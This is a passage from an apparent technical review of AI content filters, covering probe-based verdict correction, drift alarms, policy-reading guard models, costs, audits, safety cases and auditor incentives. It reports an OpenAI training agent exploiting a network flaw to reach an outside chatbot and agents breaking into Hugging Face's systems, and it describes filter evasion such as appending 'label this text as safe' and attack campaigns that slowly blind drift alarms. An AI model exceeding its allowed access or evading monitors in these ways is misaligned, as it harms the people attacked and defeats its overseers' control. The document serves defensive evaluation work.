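3. For each new exchange, the probe that matches the classifier's verdict estimates the chance that the verdict is correct.
4. If the chance is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

Suppose the classifier labels an answer safe, but the probe estimates only a 30% chance that the label is correct. The system then blocks the answer. In all 60 comparisons, training a separate probe for each label worked better than using one for both, probably because misses and false alarms have different causes.

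Reading the activations also helps, because the classifier confidently labeled many of the missed items "safe", so its score gave little sign of the error. Probes given only this score caught 10 to 48 percentage points fewer of the misses than probes that read the activations.

The table shows the results for three classifiers on two datasets, before and after correction.

| Classifier and dataset | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Earlier misses caught | Over-block rate | Agreement with human labels |
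|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
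| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

Correction raised agreement with GPT-5-Nano every time, but the probes also learned GPT-5-Nano's mistakes. On WildGuardMix, it raised WildGuard's disagreement with the human labels from 1.3% to 4.3%. WildGuard's original score was unusually good because its developers had trained it on much of this dataset. Correction can still make a good classifier worse if the labeller is less accurate.

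The share of misses caught also leaves out any new misses the system introduces. When it reverses an "unsafe" verdict, it may let through something harmful that the classifier had blocked.

### Detecting a change in traffic

The same probes can warn an operator when traffic changes. Harmful exchanges that pass the filter don't increase the number it blocks, so an operator who watches only that number could miss an attack. Sandoval and Topcu instead count the verdicts that the probes flag as doubtful, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. One count includes verdicts with less than a 50% chance of being correct, and the other those with less than a 95% chance.

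The alarm keeps a running total. Suppose 10% of verdicts are normally doubtful and the operator wants to detect an increase to 15%. Each doubtful verdict adds ln(0.15/0.10), or about 0.41, and every other verdict subtracts about 0.06, though the total never goes below zero. At the normal rate the total tends to fall, and at 15% it tends to rise until it reaches the alarm level.

To test this, they left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training and added them one at a time to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary items, and the new category's share of traffic then rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, ten per category, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic.

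At that rate, about 420 items from the campaign would already have arrived. This is useful against a flood of similar attacks, but much less so against a few people who want help with weapons, because their requests might make up only 0.01% of traffic.

The alarm went off in 14 of 90 runs on traffic without any attack. A service with a million exchanges a day would handle the equivalent of about 52 such runs, so it could expect roughly eight false alarms a day unless it recalibrated the alarm for longer periods. A simpler monitor, which compares the distribution of the classifier's scores with their usual distribution, also detected all 100 campaigns. It was slightly slower, with a median attack rate of 13.4%, but had no false alarms. On this evidence, an operator who only wants an alarm may not need the probes.

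The alarm can also miss a change completely. If a new kind of request produces wrong verdicts that the probes score as reliable, the counts stay the same. Operators should therefore keep labelling a small random sample even when there is no alarm.

### What counts as a repair

After an alarm, the operator labels 300 recent items and uses them to update the probes, then tests the update on another 300. The update passes if, compared with before the attack, recall is no more than five percentage points lower and the over-block rate is no more than five points higher. If it fails, the operator can add 300 more labels, up to four batches in all.

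This succeeded in 79 of the 100 cases, and the median number of labels was 600. When Sandoval and Topcu removed the limit on labels and used all the available data, it succeeded in 87.

"Repaired" here means the updated system passed the test. The update improved recall in only 44 of the 79 successful cases, and the median improvement across all 79 was 1.4 points. The measured recall had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the five-point tolerance, so some of the results were due to chance.

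They retrained the classifier itself in one of the cases that failed. This took about six minutes on one graphics processor and raised recall from 76% to 83%, but it also raised the over-block rate from 4.7% to 7.5%. With the retrained classifier and new probes, the system passed a larger test of 2,820 items in all five training runs. But the original classifier with new probes also passed that test, so the retraining may not have been necessary.

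Repeated attacks also weakened detection, because after each repair the system treats the new mixture of traffic as normal. In two of five sequences of attacks, it eventually failed to raise an alarm about a new campaign. In one of these, more than half of the traffic it treated as normal was attack material. An operator should keep a reference sample from before the first attack, so that harmful traffic doesn't gradually become the standard.

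The data were all in English, and each example had one question and one answer. The simulated attacks began gradually and came from one category at a time, whereas real attacks may start suddenly or mix categories. The full cycle of alarm and repair ran on only one classifier and one dataset.

### Models that read a written policy

A general model can apply a policy without being trained on examples of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text as input, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and must infer it from thousands of labelled examples. Changing a traditional classifier's policy requires retraining, whereas an operator of gpt-oss-safeguard can edit the written policy.

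OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models on texts with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model did this for 46.3% of texts, gpt-5-thinking for 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool, for 52.2%. The test is strict because a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

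More recent models still have trouble with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules each conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed similar rules in invented terms, so models couldn't rely on what they already knew about safety. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

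| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exceptions caused most of the errors in the middle column. Models often applied an exception because a phrase resembled it, without checking the rest of the conversation. gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when it checked one rule at a time, partly because each question included the relevant exceptions. However, a policy with 29 rules then needs 29 checks.

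These scores understate how well the models would work as simple filters. The average conversation broke between five and seven rules, so a model could miss several and still correctly block it. The scores matter more if the operator wants a record of which rules people broke, or responds differently to each. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge 7.9% of the conversations, and an operator has to decide in advance whether to pass or block those.

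A model may also ignore parts of the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took unsafe texts and removed from the policy only the rules those texts broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to read policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which left the policy's meaning unchanged, lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues were promoting their own guardrail and tested only small models, but any operator could repeat both checks with few resources. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar check to images by keeping the image fixed and changing the policy.

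### Accuracy, delay and cost

A trained classifier may still be the most accurate choice for a fixed policy. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Such classifiers can also be fast. The small DistilBERT filter that Kumar and colleagues tested took 0.01 seconds per prompt.

Probes use even less computation. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a Gemini model prompted to detect cyberattacks. Its overall error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that average gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The gap was wider on difficult attacks, where the probe missed 26% of those spread over several turns and 42% of those disguised by another model, while Flash missed 14% and 21%. Using a probe for the clear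 cases and Flash for the rest worked slightly better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty was large.

General models need more computation than purpose-built classifiers because they are larger and often write out their reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, and fits on one H100 graphics processor, according to its model card. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computation in some of its recent launches.

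Newer designs reduce the delay by avoiding written reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) reasons in the network's activations. It takes 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a model of the same size that writes its reasoning out, and is slightly more accurate. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree that people can edit. It first finds the relevant policy and then judges the text, and the two steps together take 240 milliseconds. It chose the right branch in 93.1% of tests, so an operator has to test the choice of policy as well as the verdict.

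| | Small trained classifier | Probe on the guarded model | General model with a written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Can be best for a fixed policy | Close to a general model on ordinary requests, worse on difficult attacks | Good on simple rules, much worse with exceptions |
| Delay | About 0.01 seconds for a very small one | Almost none | From about a quarter of a second to several seconds |
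| Main cost | Labelled training examples | Labelled examples and access to activations | Computation for every text |
| Retest after a policy edit | Everything, if the edit requires retraining | Everything that the retrained probe covers | All rules, plus whether the edit took effect |
| Retest after a supplier's update | Everything, unless the operator keeps the old weights | Everything, whenever the guarded model changes | Everything, unless the operator keeps the old weights |

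### One policy change in three filters

Suppose the operator of a homework app for teenagers decides to block tips for extreme dieting but allow explanations of the health risks. The operator needs new test examples for either kind of filter. If the filter catches all 300 test requests that it should block, the operator can claim a miss rate below 1% for the new rule. Another 300 harmless questions about food and health would give a rough estimate of the over-block rate. At a minute each, labelling all 600 takes ten hours. The operator also has to relabel any old test items about dieting.

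For a small classifier, the operator might label 5,000 training examples, which takes another 83 hours. Retraining then changes the weights used for every rule, so the operator has to choose a new threshold, run the whole regression set and repeat the adversarial tests. The operator could avoid much of this by training a second classifier only for dieting and blocking whatever either classifier flags. The old classifier's verdicts would stay the same, and the operator would only have to test the new rule and the combined over-block rate.

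A second probe would work in the same way but take much less computation, because the guarded model would have to process each training example only once and the probe could then learn from the saved activations. The examples would still need labels. Sandoval and Topcu tested a similar addition, a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request even if the answer contains nothing harmful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, two of the classifiers had a detection rate about 12 percentage points lower for violations of this rule than for violations of the others. Correction reduced the gap to less than two points, but it used about 13,000 labelled examples and left a larger gap on WildGuardMix.

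With a general model, someone can write the rule in a few minutes. The operator might start from one of the ready-made policies that OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced for gpt-oss-safeguard. But a change to one paragraph of the policy can affect the verdict on any text, so the operator has to run the whole regression set again. The exception for health risks needs particular attention, because a dangerous tip might come with a short warning that looks like an explanation. The operator should also remove the new rule temporarily and check that the dieting requests pass again. If they don't, something other than the rule is causing the verdict.

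Relaxing a policy is harder in all three cases. If the app later allows advice on fasting for religious reasons, adding another classifier or probe won't help, because the old one still blocks the request. A general model may also keep enforcing a deleted rule, as DynaGuard usually did.

### When editing text is cheaper

In this example, the general model requires ten hours of labelling and the retrained classifier requires 93, so editing does take less labour than retraining. The difference would be much smaller if a language model labelled the training examples, but the ten hours of test labels are necessary either way.

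The general model also costs more every time it runs. Suppose it costs a tenth of a cent more per exchange than a small classifier, and retraining the classifier costs $10,000. At a million exchanges a day, the general model costs an extra $1,000 a day, so retraining pays for itself if the policy lasts more than ten days. At 1,000 exchanges a day, the policy would have to last 27 years.

A common compromise is to first run a filter that uses little compute and send only suspicious texts to the general model, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. A policy edit can then fail unnoticed. If the first filter was trained to detect self-harm and weapons, it may never forward a question about dieting, and a new rule on dieting would have no effect. The operator has to test the edit through the whole system and may still have to retrain the first filter.

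General models also have more ways to go wrong. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard output "access granted" against its instructions. The attempt failed in 72.8% of tests on the larger model and 51.2% on the smaller one, and both did worse than the models they were based on. These tests covered use as a chatbot, which OpenAI doesn't recommend, but someone could similarly add "label this text as safe" to a dangerous request. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can refer to policies it wasn't given, so a sensible explanation doesn't prove that it applied the right one. A classifier that only produces a score can also be fooled, but testers only have to check the score.

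Losing control of a filter is a concern with hosted services more than with general models. An operator can download gpt-oss-safeguard, pin its digest and keep the same version for years, whereas a supplier can change a small hosted classifier overnight. An operator that relies on a hosted filter, whether general or purpose-built, should run its regression set every day and compare the verdicts with earlier ones. It first has to measure how much the verdicts vary when the filter hasn't changed, because some hosted models don't always give the same answer to the same input. Sandoval and Topcu saved GPT-5-Nano's labels partly because its randomness setting couldn't be changed.

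Probes depend on the guarded model more than other filters do. A company that updates its own chatbot can plan to retrain its probes on the same day. A customer of a closed model usually can't see the model's activations, so it can't use a probe on that model.

When a policy is new and still changing, it makes sense to start with a general model and train a small classifier once the rules have settled. The general model's verdicts can supply most of the training labels, but people should check a sample first, or the classifier will learn the general model's mistakes.

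## Independent audits, safety cases and certification

A developer can run every check described so far on its own filter and publish only the results it likes. In an audit, people who did not build the filter choose the tests and report what they find. The reliability of their verdict depends largely on what the developer lets them see.

### From scope to report

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer first state what its safeguards must achieve and which attackers they must stop. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. Outsiders should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. An auditor can follow the same steps.

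Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. For a classifier that blocks requests for help with chemical weapons, "the filter is safe" is too vague to test. A usable claim might be that version 7 of the filter, at a threshold of 0.4, misses fewer than 1% of single English requests for help with making a chemical weapon. This wording makes clear that the claim does not cover other languages or longer conversations.

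The auditor asks for the weights, the settings, the training data, the logs of past failures, and interviews with the people who can change the threshold. The auditor starts by repeating some of the developer's tests. If the developer reported a miss rate of 0.6% and the auditor gets 2% on the same items, they are probably running different filters.

The auditor then tests the filter on requests the developer has never seen. The auditor and developer should agree beforehand how to interpret the results. With 300 independent requests, no misses would support the claim that the miss rate is at most 1%, at 95% confidence, and seven or more would refute it. One to six misses would be inconclusive. Even a filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of at least one miss, so the auditor may need a larger test.

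The audit report should rank its findings by what an attacker could do with them. A program that passes all text when the filter crashes is a more urgent problem than a filter that misses two cases in 300. The report should also list whatever the auditor asked for and didn't get.

The conclusion should lapse on a fixed date, because people find new jailbreaks even when the filter stays the same. It should lapse sooner if the operator retrains the filter, raises the threshold or uses it to guard a different model.

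All this takes time, and auditors of AI systems rarely get much. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations. The standard says evaluators often need at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five days to evaluate the company's Astra model but got four.

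### What an auditor can see

An auditor who can only send queries is in much the same position as a customer. Internal access lets the auditor see how the developer built and tested the filter, and live traffic shows what it does in use.

| Question | Queries only | Weights, records and staff | Live traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it miss the auditor's examples? | Can measure | Can measure and look for causes | Can measure and look for causes |
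| Did it train on the test items? | Can only suspect | Can check the training data | Can check the training data |
| How many ordinary requests does it block? | Can only estimate | Has the developer's figures | Can measure, if people label a sample |
| How many dangerous requests get through in use? | Can't tell | Can't tell | A loose upper bound |
| Do all users get the audited filter? | Can compare verdicts | Can check files and settings | Can check logs, though attestation is stronger |
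| What happens after an alarm? | Can't tell | Can read procedures and past incidents | Can time the response |

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. Tests on the finished model can't reveal these risks.

In September 2026, an agent being trained at OpenAI used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. An auditor who tested only the monitor would have rated it well and missed the delay. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which cuts off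 a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, but this won't help much if people still take hours to give the instruction.

Full access can also give auditors more material than they can read. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. An auditor who uses such tools should measure their miss rate too, for example by planting known incidents in the logs.

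### A safety case for one classifier

A safety case uses audit findings to support a decision about a filter. It argues, step by step, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, which the findings alone don't show. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to encourage such arguments for whole deployed systems instead of just for models. They think testing isn't enough because people also need to know how a system works and how it fails. They treat learned components as untrusted because nobody knows this about them.

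The UK institute and several collaborators have published a worked example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025). It starts with a red team that tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many answers each attacker gets over time. Attackers get a time penalty instead of a ban whenever the system would have banned them, and a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

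An "uplift model" then turns the delay into an estimate of risk:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Getting past the safeguards takes an extra time E, so someone who would have a given chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant needs t + E to have the same chance with a guarded one. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

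In a hypothetical example, 20 people a year attempt a chemical attack. With an unguarded assistant, each has a 1% chance of success after 30 days of work and none before that. If 40% of them persist for 30 days, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.08 a year. If the filter adds 60 days and 5% persist for the full 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.01 a year. If 0.004 successes a year would have happened without any assistant, the guarded assistant adds 0.006 a year.

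A short safety case for the classifier could then look like this:

- **Top claim:** the assistant adds fewer than 0.01 expected successful attacks a year.
  - The only serious route to harm is by helping novices over several weeks. *Evidence:* tests of the model's abilities, and expert judgement.
  - The filter and account bans add at least 60 days. *Evidence:* the red team's records, the test of bans, and a check that the deployed filter is the one people attacked.
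  - At most 5% of attackers will persist for 90 days. *Evidence:* expert judgement. **This is the weakest link.**
  - The developer will notice a new universal jailbreak and respond within a month. *Evidence:* continued red-teaming, rewards for reported jailbreaks, and records of practice drills.

If 10% of attackers persisted instead of 5%, the assistant would add 0.016 attacks a year and the top claim would be false. Nobody has good data on how long such people persist, and more testing of the filter wouldn't provide any. The developer could look for a filter that adds enough delay that the top claim would still be true under a pessimistic guess about persistence.

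Clymer and colleagues' own example has the same weakness, because expert assessment is the only evidence they list for several claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the uplift model's assumptions are cautious. They call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters but think it is generally more helpful than no model. This seems right, since a developer that releases an AI model without an uplift model is still guessing the same quantities.

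Whether a one-month response is fast enough also depends on the kind of harm. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still had weeks of work to do. A person who needs only a few answers to break into a computer could finish long before the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

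### Whether two guards fail together

A second guard could strengthen the safety case. If the guard is itself learned, Bloomfield and Rushby want it to be demonstrably more reliable than the system it checks, and diverse, meaning different enough from that system to fail on different inputs.

How much a second guard helps depends on the correlation ρ between the two guards' misses. If each misses a share p of dangerous items, both miss

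p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

For two guards that each miss 1%, a correlation of only 0.3 raises this from 0.01% to 0.31%.

The evidence so far on combining different guards is discouraging. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) finds shared errors among language models that judge the actions of AI agents, even when the models come from different vendors. Written rules differ more obviously from these models, but they are little use if they miss half of what they should catch, and the same paper cites a set of rules with a miss rate of 52.9%.

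The correlation between safeguards' misses is harder to measure when a safeguard misses few attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one safeguard blocked 96% of the attacked prompts, which left too few misses to compare usefully. The other six gave unstable results, with repeated runs of the same safeguard correlating at only 0.31 to 0.47. Even two safeguards with identical weaknesses would therefore show a correlation below 0.5, so a low correlation in such a test is weak evidence that safeguards fail independently.

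An auditor can avoid the problem by attacking both guards at once and counting the attacks that get past both, though this needs many more examples.

### How aviation handles learned components

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, covers only traditional programs. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a NASA study of what evidence for a learned component might look like. A camera on the right wing of an unmanned aircraft films the runway. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points, and a simple controller steers.

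The study follows 2021 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The guidance sets objectives for how people will use the system and for its safety assessment, data, training and the reduction of remaining risks. He and Schumann's tool runs the aircraft in a flight simulator and chooses each new test where the result is expected to be most informative. Since a run takes about three minutes, one simulator can complete at most 480 a day.

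One of the two networks compared had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors. Testing the networks alone would have made them look worse than the complete system. The analysis also showed that one set of training data had no examples of an aircraft entering halfway along the runway.

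With dirt on the camera lens, the first network did better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places, while the second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. He and Schumann therefore add a monitor that switches to whichever network suits the conditions, or to a conventional fallback if neither does. To prevent constant switching, one rule requires the image to stay blurred for ten seconds before the monitor switches. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would cover 50 metres in that time, so a safety argument needs evidence that the first network can handle the blur for that long.

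The researchers He and Schumann describe the monitor's verdict as assured even though the networks are not. This claim is too strong because engineers can certify the code that applies the switching rules, but the rules themselves come from simulated runs, and real dirt or fog may affect the camera differently than in simulation.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Conventional aircraft software | Final |
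| ASTM F3269 | Runtime monitors with a trusted fallback | Final |
| EASA's 2021 concept paper | Learned components that assist people | Guidance only; EASA issued a second version in 2024 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development of learned aircraft components | Still a draft in 2025 |

### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have started to use the language of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. In November, Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which OpenAI's models act as agents must have an approved safety case. This approval is useful discipline, but it isn't an audit because OpenAI is approving its own case.

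OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, describes four layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, then adds the public version's classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons once employees use a model for ordinary work. A safety case for those classifiers would have to treat internal and public use separately, because the models employees use can also reach internal messages and source code.

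Outside scrutiny is mostly voluntary. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. As NPR describes it, the accord includes no specific request for evidence about filters. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its next step, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, as part of meeting that commitment.

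The four assessors are METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. One of their questions is whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test its monitors. The monitor tests are the part closest to an audit of a filter.

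The terms leave OpenAI considerable control. It chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and Apollo can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the assessments but points out that they involve far less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

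The law so far contains little about filters. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and California has a registry for AI auditors. A registry helps people find an auditor but doesn't require anyone to test a filter. The Illinois requirement may not lead to filter testing either, if the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan and the plan sets no error rate.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to reduce serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these duties and California's frontier AI law in one process. Evidence about filters could help a developer comply, but the Act sets no maximum miss rate. According to NPR, it recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them.

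The Act is stricter about machines. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside assessment. A learned filter that overrides a machine's controls could fall into this class, though a chatbot's guardrail normally wouldn't. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, the maker of a filter in this class would have to show that it is accurate and robust.

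### Who pays the auditor

Some people want governments to license private auditors. Under a proposal promoted by the nonprofit Fathom, the government would also set the safety outcomes, and developers who volunteered for certification would get some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark have proposed a similar system in which the private regulator could also impose penalties. Supporters argue that specialists understand the technology better than officials do, and that separating technical findings from political decisions protects the findings.

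Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that auditors who depend on developers for their income will compete to be quick, cheap and lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency was too strict, a bank could go to another, so the agencies gave top ratings to risky loans. Governments had certified the agencies, but the banks were still their customers.

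Penalties may be too small to deter lenient audits. Scholl mentions that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. If an auditor earned $2 million a year from a client and a lenient report had a 1% chance of leading to such a fine, the expected fine would be $7,450. The risk to an auditor's reputation might be a stronger deterrent, but Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

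Nonprofits have conflicts of interest too, even when they take no fee. METR discloses that access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Bloomfield told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have already encountered those they assess. Excluding everyone with such connections would leave auditors who might not recognise a bad filter.

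Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve auditing, but auditors could compete on measured skill instead. A regulator could give each auditor 20 filters, each with a known flaw, pay auditors from a common fund, and send more work to those that find the most flaws. Developers and the public could see each auditor's miss rate, which would be 40% for one that found 12 of the 20 flaws.
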